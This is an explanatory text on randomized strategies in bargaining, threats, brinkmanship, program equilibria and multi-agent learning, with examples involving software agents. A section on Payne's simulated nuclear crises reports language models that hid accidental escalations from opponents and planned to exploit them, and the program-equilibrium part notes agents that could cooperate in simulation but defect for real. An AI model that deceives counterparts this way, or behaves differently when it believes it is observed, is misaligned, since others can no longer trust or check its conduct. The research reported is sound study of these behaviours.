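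A proposer that knows the responder's policy and cares only about its own payoff will offer 5, whether the responder always refuses lower offers or only sometimes does. Random refusal is better only when the proposer makes a low offer anyway. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky's reason for leniency, that the offer "could be an honest mistake".

### When the proposer doesn't know the policy

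If the proposer doesn't know the policy, random refusal can't influence its offer, and a responder offered 4 just gives up 0.67 on average. Even a responder whose policy is known may be tempted to accept, since refusing can't change an offer that has already arrived. Yudkowsky replies that a proposer able to predict the responder has already taken its answer into account, so the responder should follow the policy that brings the best offers. His reply assumes that each agent knows the other's decision procedure, and he presents the rule as an informal suggestion, not a result from a formal theory.

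A proposer that can't observe a responder's policy directly can learn it from the responder's reputation. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes refusing an offer of 4 with probability 17 percent as something an agent could become known for. Suppose a proposer offers 4 until it understands the policy and 5 afterward. Compared with always accepting 4, the responder loses 0.67 per deal at first and later gains 1 per deal. If the proposer needs ten deals to learn, the next seven make up for the loss. But learning from experience alone is slow, because 16 percent of the time a proposer will see ten offers of 4 accepted in a row. The proposer can learn faster if the responder publishes the policy and lets code make the random draw.

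Yudkowsky's margin is also very thin. If the amounts are in dollars, offering 4 instead of 5 costs the proposer about one cent on average. A proposer that wrongly estimates the chance of acceptance at 85 percent will expect $5.10 from the low offer and make it. Accepting only 80 percent of the time would lower the proposer's true expected payoff to $4.80, but it would cost the responder another 13 cents per low offer.

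Proposers may also be unable to tell strict responders from lenient ones. In an example on Arbital's page, most responders accept an offer of 3 with probability 70 percent, but some do so with probability 90 percent. If more than one responder in 14 is lenient, proposers gain by offering 3. Strict responders would then have to refuse more often to protect themselves.

People refuse very low offers far more often than the rule requires. The same page lists human acceptance rates of 79 percent for an offer of 4, 45 percent for 3 and 20 percent for 1. But people who scored high on a test of careful reasoning accepted 92 percent of offers of 4, so a proposer facing them would expect 5.52 from offering 4 and only 4.95 from offering 5. According to the page, people accept an offer of 2 much more readily if they know the proposer was not allowed to offer more. An agent should make a similar exception,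 since refusing can't improve an offer the proposer couldn't raise.

Language models may be less inclined than people to refuse offers. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* cites a 2024 study of the ultimatum game in which models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to human behavior. In the usual theoretical solution, the responder accepts almost any offer. An operator who wants an agent to refuse some offers should therefore set that policy explicitly.

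A proposer can defeat the rule by repeating its offer. If the responder makes a new draw each time, a proposer that offers 4 up to three times will succeed more than 99 percent of the time and get nearly 6 on average. The responder should therefore draw once for each deal and apply the result to every later offer that is no better. Yudkowsky also warns that a penalty has no effect if the other side can get the same deal from someone else.

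### When both sides think they are being fair

Even honest agents lose out when they disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer A thinks it deserves 6 of the 10, while B thinks 5 each is fair. If A always offers 4, B's random refusals leave A with just under 5 on average and B with 3.33.

A can also randomize. If it offers 5 with probability 2/5 and 4 otherwise, B expects about 4, the share that A considers fair for B. A expects about 5, the share that B considers fair for A. Together they lose about 1 of the 10, the amount by which their claims exceed the total. If each claimed 7, each would expect about 3 and they would lose 4.

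In a comment on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side exactly what the other considers its fair share. Another commenter objected that each player's claim would then affect only its rival's payoff, so a player could hurt its rival without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this by slightly reducing a player's own payoff with each step it takes away from fairness. Some waste may be unavoidable. According to Arbital, Armstrong had proved that any bargaining rule that always reaches an efficient outcome gives agents some incentive to lie about what they want. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalized Yudkowsky's idea to games in which each player has its own set of outcomes that it doesn't regard as exploitation.

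A and B could avoid the waste in their dispute by tossing a shared coin to choose between their two proposals. A would then expect 5.5 and B 4.5. But A could raise its expected share to 7 by claiming 9. A coin toss is therefore safer when the prize's size and rules are fixed than when the agents choose their own claims.

If the deal can be divided, shrinking it works as well as random refusal. When A offers 4, B can accept the proposed terms for slightly less than five-sixths of the work. A then gets just under 5 and B about 3.33, the same as their averages under random refusal, but neither risks leaving with nothing. B should refuse at random only when it has to take the whole deal or none of it.

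## Threats that leave something to chance

Sometimes the only punishment an agent can threaten is far too large for the offence. Suppose a supplier's agent sells data to a customer's agent, which sometimes exceeds its agreed limit. The supplier can't fine the customer or slow it down. It can only close the account, which would hurt both companies badly. It could threaten to close the account with a small probability each time the customer exceeds the limit, instead of with certainty.

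In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960 and largely about nuclear war, Schelling (1980) describes two ways a threat can use chance. The threatener can scale down a punishment by threatening to carry it out only with a set probability, or start a danger that neither side fully controls.

### Scaling down a punishment

Let *G* be what the target gains by defying the threat and *L* what it loses if punished, both compared with complying. If punishment follows with probability *q*, the target's average gain from defying is

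(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

The threat deters when this is negative, which means

*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If exceeding the limit gains the customer 2 and losing the account would leave it 98 worse off, any probability of losing the account above 2 percent is enough to deter it.

The reason to threaten a chance of closure rather than certain closure is that the threat may fail, for instance because the customer's agent never reads the warning. Schelling points out that a threat, unlike a promise, burdens its maker when it fails rather than when it succeeds, so an oversized threat does no harm if it is sure to work. Suppose the threat fails in this way 5 percent of the time. The supplier gains 1 if the customer complies, gets 0 if it lets an offence pass, and loses 50 if it closes the account.

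| Threatened chance of closure | Customer's average gain from defying | Supplier expects |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | −0.50 |
| 3% | −1 | 0.88 |
| 10% | −8 | 0.70 |
| 50% | −48 | −0.30 |
| 100% | −98 | −1.55 |

Here the threat is worth making only if the probability of closing the account is between 2 and 38 percent. A 1 percent chance is worse than no threat, because the customer ignores it and the supplier still sometimes has to close the account.

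The best threat in Schelling's model uses the lowest probability that works, which leaves no margin for misjudging the customer's gain. A customer that gains 4 instead of 2 would ignore a 3 percent threat. Raising the probability to 10 percent lowers the supplier's average payoff by less than 0.2 and deters any customer that gains up to about 10.9. Schelling accepts that when targets differ, a higher probability will deter more of them.

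He also shows that a chance of a punishment is equivalent to a fraction of that punishment. If briefly suspending the account did each side 3 percent of the harm of closing it, a certain suspension would give both sides the same average payoffs as a 3 percent chance of closure. The supplier should prefer the suspension, because it would then never lose the account to an unlucky draw. It might also find a sanction that hurts the customer but barely hurts the supplier. Lowering the probability of closure can't do that, because it reduces both sides' average losses in the same proportion.

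A threat can also be carried out by mistake against someone who complied. Suppose the supplier's system closes the accounts of compliant customers at a tenth of the rate for offenders. Even if every customer complies, the threat is then worth making only if the rate for offenders is below about 20 percent. If compliant customers lose their accounts at half the offenders' rate, the offenders' rate must be below 3.9 percent. Schelling does not adjust the minimum rate needed for deterrence to account for such mistakes, but a customer that may lose its account anyway has less reason to comply. When compliant customers lose their accounts at half the offenders' rate, that minimum rises to 3.9 percent too, so no rate that deters customers is low enough to make the threat worth making.

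### A danger that neither side controls

A small probability doesn't make a threat believable by itself. If the draw comes up for closing the account, the supplier will lose 50 and gain nothing by going through with it, so it will be tempted to ignore the result. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, observes that threats in general have a built-in implausibility because carrying them out hurts whoever made them.

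Schelling advises against saying only that one *may* punish, because this reveals that the threatener still has a choice, and the other side can guess what it will prefer when the time comes. He makes an exception for threats whose outcome the threatener can't fully control. Nobody believes a passenger in a rowing boat who threatens to tip it over and drown everyone. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other passenger has a reason to give in. Running a small risk is believable because the expected harm is small and nobody has to decide afterward to cause the disaster.

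In Schelling's ideal version, the threatener sets down a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and, with a known probability, starts a total war. The box keeps running until the other side meets the threatener's demands, and the threatener can't stop it sooner. The probability has to be small because the danger begins before anyone can comply. If compliance takes three days, a daily chance of 1 percent adds up to about a 3 percent chance of war, but a daily chance of 50 percent makes war almost 90 percent likely.

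Schelling defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that one does not completely control. He describes the brink as a slope that gets steeper on the way down, where a person may slip despite trying not to. In real crises, the chance comes from false alarms, misunderstandings, panic and hasty decisions rather than from a randomizing device. McDermott and a co-author argue in *International Security* that this chance becomes leverage through individual differences in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience.

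### The largest risk a side will run

Suppose two companies' agents both want to run large jobs on a shared server tonight, and each wants the other to wait. The more they run at once, the likelier a crash that destroys both companies' data. For agent A, getting its way is worth 10, giving way is worth 0 and a crash is worth −90. Suppose that if A presses on, the server crashes with probability *r*, and otherwise B gives way. A then does better by pressing on than by yielding if

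(1 − *r*) × win + *r* × disaster > yield

which gives

*r* < (win − yield)/(win − disaster)

A's limit is therefore 10/100, or 10 percent. If B would lose 10 by waiting and its other payoffs match A's, B's limit is 20 percent. The side with more to lose by giving way can accept more risk. These limits hold only if the other side is certain to give way when there is no crash. If A thinks B will give way only half the time, and plans to give way itself otherwise, A's limit drops to 5.3 percent.

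Theorists of brinkmanship call this limit a side's resolve. If both agents know both limits, A should give way at once, and neither runs any risk. The contest becomes dangerous when they are unsure of each other's limits. Robert Powell (1988) models a nuclear crisis as a bargaining game in which neither state knows the other's resolve. The states move in turn, and each can back down or raise the shared risk. A state that raises the risk may make a less determined opponent back down, but if the opponent is determined, it has endangered both states for nothing. In the server example, starting a job that adds a 5 percent risk of a crash is worthwhile for A if A thinks B is more than 47 percent likely to give way afterward.

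In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell adds a choice of how much military power to use, where using more also raises the risk. Powell's main result is that a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. An agent that expects a determined rival should likewise start with a small job, if it presses on at all.

### Whether the risk ends a conflict or feeds it

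A random threat lets an agent resist acts too small to justify the full punishment, and if the threat fails to deter, the punishment usually doesn't follow. In Schelling's example, a country threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. If its adversary goes ahead anyway, the country still has nineteen-to-one odds of avoiding the war. A risk that builds slowly also gives the other side time to back down, which an immediate punishment does not.

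But small risks add up. A 1 percent chance of disaster each week comes to 41 percent over a year, or 65 percent if each side creates its own such risk. A risk that A has already survived, like a past bid in the dollar auction, no longer counts against continuing, so A weighs only the next 5 percent against the prize. After five such steps, A has run a total risk of 23 percent, more than twice what it would have accepted at the start.

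Each time B holds out, A should become less confident that B will yield. But A may also conclude from its survival that the steps were safe. Schelling compares this inference to deciding that Russian roulette isn't dangerous after surviving one turn.

Threats that rely on chance are most useful when only one side can create the risk and the other can quickly do what is asked. If both sides start processes that keep risking disaster and that they can't stop, and their demands can't both be met, disaster will eventually happen. Even when the sides can stop, they may fall into an escalation trap, in which each keeps finding one more step worthwhile.

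A non-random alternative to such threats is a limited step that achieves something by itself. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary if it has a conventional military option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. An agent might similarly reserve a fixed part of the server's capacity. But limited steps between nuclear powers still carry some risk. In the model in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a conventional conflict can escalate into a nuclear exchange by accident.

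### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, making 21 in all. Every turn, both players declared an intention and then simultaneously chose one of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They didn't have to do what they had declared.

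The simulation sometimes replaced a player's chosen move with a move one to three steps more extreme. This could happen only to nuclear-level moves, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The simulation told the affected player that the move was an accident, but showed the opponent only the move.

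Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider it, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Some models planned to take advantage of the accidents. Gemini, for example, reasoned that an accident had probably made it seem more willing to take risks to its opponent than it was, and decided to use that impression to secure its gains.

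GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it had chosen a campaign of multiple tactical nuclear strikes, three steps below, and the accident was the largest the rules allowed. A few of the paper's footnotes describe these wars as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text explains that they were accidents. Any accident after a final warning leads to all-out war, so a player that issues the warning runs a 5 to 15 percent risk of war, much as on Schelling's slope. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

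Opponents de-escalated, which meant only that they chose a less aggressive move, after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. After actual nuclear strikes the rate was even lower, 18 percent by one count in the paper and 14 percent by another. No player ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing, and brinkmanship can't end a dispute unless somebody is willing to concede.

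The scoring probably explains some of this. The player that made the more extreme move gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both players chose it on the same turn. An extreme move could therefore benefit the player who made it, whereas in Schelling's account both sides dread the disaster. Payne also doesn't report the rate of de-escalation after non-nuclear moves, so we can't tell from the 25 percent figure whether nuclear threats made retreat more or less likely.

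Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, in which it escalated much further. The formula for the largest acceptable risk predicts this. When there is no later turn in which to recover, yielding means certain defeat, so the agent has less to lose by taking a larger risk. An agent that behaves cautiously in a test without a deadline may take far greater risks when a deadline is near.

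### The madman theory

Some leaders have tried to gain leverage by seeming irrational. Richard Nixon's version became known as the madman theory. An essay on History News Network explains the logic with two people on a cliff, where one wins a large prize when the other gives in. A threat to jump and drag the other along isn't believable, but one of them can make a believable threat by dancing closer and closer to the edge. A dancer who seems mad can appear willing to take more risk than a sane rival.

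The madman strategy differs from acting on a stated probability because the madman tries to make others overestimate how likely he is to do something terrible, and they have no way to check. Schelling thinks it can make sense to keep an enemy guessing about events that nobody controls, but not about one's own motives. An enemy may assume that a threatener who is still free to choose will back down.

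In Payne's games, Gemini relied on unpredictability most often and won least.

| Model | Treated unpredictability as a strategy | Matched its declared intention | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% of turns | 72% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 50% | 4 of 12 |

Three models are too few to show that unpredictability made Gemini lose, and Claude used the idea more than GPT-5.2 did but also won more. The prompts also encouraged it by describing one of the two leaders as unpredictable and known for keeping adversaries guessing. None of the models set a probability or drew a random number, so the games tested erratic behavior and a reputation for it, not a declared random threat.

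### What later tests add

All three of Payne's models have since been superseded. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, which Payne also tested, and newer versions of Claude and Gemini. Its 76 crisis scenarios were multiple-choice questions about what a named state should do. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers and threatening nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

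This figure counts answers, while Payne's 95 percent counts whole games in which at least one player used nuclear weapons, which explains part of the large difference between them. If two players each had an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons per turn, at least one would use them in 55 percent of twenty-turn games. The rest of the difference may come from the games having an opponent, a score and sometimes a deadline, which the multiple-choice questions lacked.

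The benchmark also shows that models can randomize without anyone planning it. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such variation carries the danger of a random threat but is unlikely to deter anyone, because the other side doesn't know the odds.

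Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also found that having some models reason in Japanese instead of English made them much less likely to advise a nuclear strike. Neither study repeated Payne's game or included accidents, so the evidence on how models handle accidental escalation still comes from 21 games.

### Automated threats

Letting a machine carry out a threat can make the threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this on over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that humans controlled the launch, while others read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

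Among the public, automation raised the belief that Russia would carry out the threat by more than 13 percentage points. Among members of parliament, it raised support for backing down by 9 points, although they did not find the automated threat more believable on average. So few members took part that the 9-point increase could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference would be about 10 points if they were split evenly into two groups and each gave one yes-or-no answer.

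Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members of parliament may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, and backed down to be safe. A software agent that maximizes its expected payoff would instead act on its best estimate of the probability, however uncertain that estimate was.

Automating a threat commits the threatener to it but doesn't make it random. The system in the survey would attack every time its sensors detected an intervention, with no chance to reconsider. Malfunctions and hacking would add some randomness, but nobody would have chosen the odds. A random threat without commitment is also weak, because the threatener can ignore the draw. Schelling's black box avoids both problems by setting known odds and then carrying out the result automatically. Schelling adds that a more automatic mechanism can be less risky, since the enemy has less reason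 to prolong the danger to test the threatener's nerve.

The supplier could do the same with a short program that makes the draw and closes the account on certain results. The supplier would still have to convince the customer that the program exists and that nobody will override it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that states have an incentive to bluff about automation and are unlikely to share the code that would prove their claims.

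But the customer doesn't have to be fully convinced that the program is real. It complies if its estimate of that probability, multiplied by the threatened chance of closure, exceeds 2 percent. A customer that puts the probability at 50 percent would ignore a 3 percent threat but comply with a 5 percent one.

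## Agents that simulate each other

A customer's agent could test whether the supplier's program is trustworthy by running a copy of it. Checks like this can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But if both agents check, each simulation can start another without end, so that neither agent reaches a decision.

Suppose two companies' agents play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent can read and run the other's code. An obvious program for agent A would run B's program against its own and copy B's move, which gives B a reason to cooperate. But if B uses the same program, A's program starts B's, which starts a new copy of A's, and so on without end, so neither agent ever acts.

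Game theorists call this a program game, because the players submit programs that can read each other's code. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game. In the oldest solution, which avoids simulation, a program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither company gains by submitting a different program. But a single extra space in one program makes both defect. Looser text checks are easy to fool. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, describes an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. He recalls that the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

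### A small chance of not looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, keeps the simulation but adds a random draw:

1. With probability *e*, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its opponent.
3. Do whatever the simulated program did.

If both agents use this program, the chain of simulations stops at each level with probability *e*. The chance that it continues past *k* levels is (1 − *e*)^*k*, which shrinks toward zero as *k* grows, so the chain is certain to end. It has 1/*e* levels on average, counting the first program. When *e* is 0.1, the average is ten levels, and about 1 percent of chains go past 44.

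The chain can stop only when the deepest program cooperates. Every program above it copies that move, so both agents always cooperate. The random draw affects only how long they take.

Each level of simulation needs its own random draw. If every simulated copy started from the same seed, all the copies would draw the same number, and the chain of simulations would stop either immediately or never.

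### How large the chance can be

Suppose A uses Oesterheld's program and B's program defects against it with probability *q*. A copies a simulated run of B's program, which uses different random numbers from the real run. A therefore defects with probability *a* = (1 − *e*)*q*, whatever B does in the real run. B's average payoff is

3(1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) + 5*q*(1 − *a*) + *qa* = 3 + (3*e* − 1)*q* − (1 − *e*)*q*²

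If *e* is at most 1/3, this never exceeds the 3 that B gets by cooperating. If *e* is larger, B gains by defecting occasionally.

As with generous tit-for-tat, a designer who considered only partners that always defect would set the limit on *e* too high, at 1/2. When *e* is 0.4, a program that always defects gets 2.6, which is less than it would get by always cooperating. A program that defects one time in six gets 3.02, which is slightly more, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

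| *e* | Average levels between two copies | Most any partner can earn | A constant defector earns | The program earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 3 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3 | 2.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.02 | 2.60 | 0.60 |

The limit depends on the payoffs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to 2/3.

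A small *e* protects the program better but requires more simulations, which takes a lot of compute if each one runs a large model. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that a compiler could recognize two programs of this kind and work out the result without running the whole chain.

The program resembles tit-for-tat in a repeated game that may end after any round. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, in which tit-for-tat cooperates because it has no earlier move to copy. Each level above corresponds to a later round, and the real decision corresponds to the last one. The chance of another round is 1 − *e*. Tit-for-tat deters defection only if this chance is at least 2/3, so *e* can be at most 1/3, the same limit as for the program.

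This only works if B's program can't tell a simulation from the real interaction. If it could, for example because the simulation had no network connection, it could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real interaction.

### Solutions without a random draw

A fixed limit on simulation depth has the same weakness if the programs pass the depth count to each simulation. The count shows which run is real, so B's program can defect at level one and cooperate at every deeper level. A host system could hide the count, but both companies would have to trust the host.

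Programs can also reason about each other using proofs instead of simulations. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies such programs. The simplest cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two of these programs will find the proofs and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. However, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas simulating one only requires running it.

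The two companies don't have to choose the same method. Oesterheld shows that the random program and the simplest proof-based program cooperate with each other. A stricter proof-based program cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a constant defector with at least a set probability. The random program defects against a constant defector with probability 1 − *e*. If the required probability is higher than that, the stricter program defects, and the random program then cooperates only with probability *e*. Lowering *e* can solve this, unless the required probability is 1.

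The random program also cooperates with a partner that cooperates unconditionally, although it could earn 5 by defecting. Filan considers this a flaw. Oesterheld replies that submitting such a partner may not be as naive as it looks, because its designer may have chosen at random between it and a program that cooperates only with agents that treat unconditional cooperators well.

### Three or more agents

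The method can fail when each of three agents has to check both of the others. Each level then starts two simulations instead of one, and if the chance *e* that a draw stops a simulation is too low, the simulations multiply faster than the draws stop them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that when *e* is below 1/2, the chance of ever finishing is at most *e*/(1 − *e*), or about 11 percent when *e* is 0.1.

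One solution is to give every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below *e*, the program acts without simulating any programs. Otherwise, it simulates all of them, including itself, on shortened versions of the list.

Suppose *e* is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Programs that receive the list from 0.04 onward act immediately. Programs that receive it from 0.35 onward first simulate every program with the list from 0.04 onward, then respond to the simulated actions. The real programs receive the whole list, so they have the results of two earlier rounds before they act. Every simulation stops at 0.04, so none can run forever.

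The programs should store each result and reuse it, because most of the simulations are duplicates. Without storage, the average running time is infinite when *e* is small, even though every run eventually ends.

With a shared list of random numbers, any number of agents can sustain any combination of average payoffs they could reach together, as long as each gets more than the others could hold it down to. But the agents have to agree on where the list comes from and how to use it, and they may have to punish an agent for using private random numbers. If the agents choose different values of *e*, their programs still finish, but the guarantee about payoffs no longer applies.

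Cooper and colleagues use three pirates with 30 gold pieces to show why a shared list matters. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, he enforces an equal split that leaves each pirate with 9, but one pirate alone can't use the lawyer to stop a defector. With a shared list, the other two pirates see the same defection in their simulations and both hire the lawyer, so the defector gets 9 instead of the 10 he would get by cooperating.

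If each pirate has a private list of random numbers, two pirates simulating the first may see different actions. Suppose the first pirate defects three times in four. Each of the others simulates that pirate with different random numbers and sees a defection at most three-quarters of the time. Their simulations are independent, so both hire the lawyer at most 9 times in 16. The first pirate then averages at least 10.75, which is better than cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages at least 10.66.

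Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating only if they punish defectors by never halting. Private randomness is enough in games where each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, because the agents then don't need to punish at the same time.

### When randomness makes simulation useless

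Randomness can also prevent simulation from building trust. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) analyzes games in which only one player can simulate the other, for a fee.

In the main example, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. If she lends and the robot cooperates, she and Bob each earn $20,000. If she lends and the robot defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. Without simulation, defecting is never worse for Bob than cooperating, so Alice walks out.

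Suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn what the robot will do. In one equilibrium, Bob submits a robot that defects 2 percent of the time. Alice simulates it 80 percent of the time and otherwise trusts it without simulating. Alice averages 17.6 and Bob averages 20. Bob can't make the robot defect more often, because Alice would then always simulate it.

Now suppose the robot draws its random numbers from a source that Alice can't predict, so the simulation reveals only its probabilities. Alice doesn't lose money on average by lending if the robot cooperates at least 83.3 percent of the time (100/120). Once she has paid for the simulation, the fee no longer affects her choice, so Bob can lower the robot's cooperation rate to 83.3 percent and she will still lend. But she then earns nothing on average from the loan and loses the fee of 2, so she has no reason to simulate. Without the threat of simulation,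 Bob's robot would always defect, so the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where the simulated player sees the simulator's action before choosing its own, and never picks a reply when another would be better for both. In these cases, simulation that reveals only probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game.

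They also prove that it can help in other kinds of games:

- **Partial trust.** Alice can make a safer loan, and the robot can't tell which kind it has received.
- **Trust with coordination.** The players must first agree on one of several deals and prefer different ones. Simulation can help if Bob loses enough when Alice backs out of a deal.
- **Privacy.** Bob must protect his profits with a password. If Alice could predict his exact choices, she could steal them, so he would refuse to deal with her. If she learns only his probabilities, a random password stays secret.

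In the partial-trust example, the safer loan pays each player 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. Bob no longer wants to lower the robot's cooperation rate to 83.3 percent, because Alice would switch to the safer loan once the rate fell below 88.2 percent (75/85). His average payoff from a simulated robot would then fall from 29 to at most about 14.

With a fee of 2, this leads to an equilibrium in which Bob submits the 88.2 percent robot 92 percent of the time and a robot that always defects 8 percent of the time. Alice simulates 31 percent of the time and otherwise makes the safer loan. Her average payoff is 3.4 and his is 17.2. Such equilibria exist if the safer loan has a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss and Bob earns enough from full trust.

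Even when this kind of simulation helps, the original equilibria remain, so the players may stay in a bad one. Kovařík and colleagues also show that determining whether simulation helps in a given game is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly for every large game.

Oesterheld's program can't predict its partner's random draws either, but it still works. It copies what its partner does in one simulated run, so if the partner defects slightly more often, so does the program. Alice instead makes the best choice for herself given the odds, so she keeps lending at any defection rate below the point where lending loses money.

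Alice could solve this by committing to a stricter rule, such as running the robot *n* times and lending only if it cooperates every time. If the robot defects with probability *d*, Bob's average payoff is (1 − *d*)^*n* × (20 + 80*d*). With one run, he does best with a robot that defects 3/8 of the time, which earns him 31.25. With four runs, any defection lowers his payoff, so he should submit a robot that always cooperates. At a fee of 2 per run, Alice would keep 12 of her 20. Cooper and colleagues use the same idea in a smaller trust game, where two runs are enough. But the rule has to bind Alice, because once Bob submits a robot that always cooperates, she would rather skip the tests.

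Bob could also give Alice the seed for the robot's random numbers. She could then predict its exact action, which makes the first equilibrium possible again. He should generate his passwords from a different seed.

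## Exploring to leave an inferior equilibrium

Agents often can't run each other's programs and may not know the payoffs, so they have to learn what works by trying it. Exploration means trying actions that don't currently look best, in order to learn about them, and most learning programs do this at random. A single agent that explores long enough will find its best action. But when several agents learn at the same time, each one's exploration distorts what the others learn, and the group can settle on an inferior outcome.

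### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, a small example still used as a test, for instance in *QSIM* (2026). Two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff shown in the table. The last column and the last row give each action's average payoff against a partner that chooses at random.

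| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| **B's average** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

The agents do best if both play action 1, which gives a reward of 11. But early in learning, each agent's partner is still choosing more or less at random, and action 1 then averages −6.33, so it looks like the worst action to B and the second worst to A. Action 3 looks best to both, so they start by playing it together and get 5. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this problem relative overgeneralization, in which agents prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions do better against arbitrary partners.

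The agents then move part of the way towards the best outcome. Once A plays 3 steadily, B finds that action 2 yields 6 and switches to it. A then finds that action 2 yields 7 and follows. They stop there because neither can gain by changing its action alone, and an agent that tries action 1 gets −30. Claus and Boutilier observed this path in simulations of 2,500 rounds with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action yields. They also proved that such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if their exploration decreases in a suitable way.

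More information made little difference. Some agents saw each other's choices and learned the value of every pair of actions, so they could discover that one pair yields 11. But they still judged each action by how often their partner had made each choice in the past, so if the partner had almost always played 2, they rated action 1 very low.

### Why more random exploration doesn't help

Suppose the agents have settled on action 2, and each explores one time in ten by picking one of the three actions at random. Each then plays action 1 once in 30 rounds on average, so both play it together once in 900. For every time they reach this best pair, each agent also plays action 1 about 28 times while the other plays action 2. Action 1 therefore averages −27.6 for each agent, while action 2 averages more than 5. Finding the best pair barely changes their estimates.

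Exploration is also expensive here. It lowers the pair's average payoff from 7 to 4.4 per round.

When the agents explore more, they play the best pair more often, but each also faces a partner who acts more randomly. If both always chose at random, they would play the best pair once in nine rounds, and their average payoffs would be those in the table, where action 3 looks best. For action 1 to look best to A when B otherwise plays 2, B has to play 1 at least 77 percent of the time. Independent exploration at a modest rate never brings B close to that frequency.

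Exploration causes a further problem in larger groups because someone is usually exploring. If 16 agents each explore one time in ten, at least one explores in 81 percent of rounds. In those rounds, the others may get bad results that have nothing to do with their own choices. Wei and Luke show that such results can undo successful learning. In one of their runs, both agents had learned to prefer the best action after about 2,000 steps, but continued exploration lowered its estimated value until they settled on an inferior pair of actions.

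### Forgiving a partner's early mistakes

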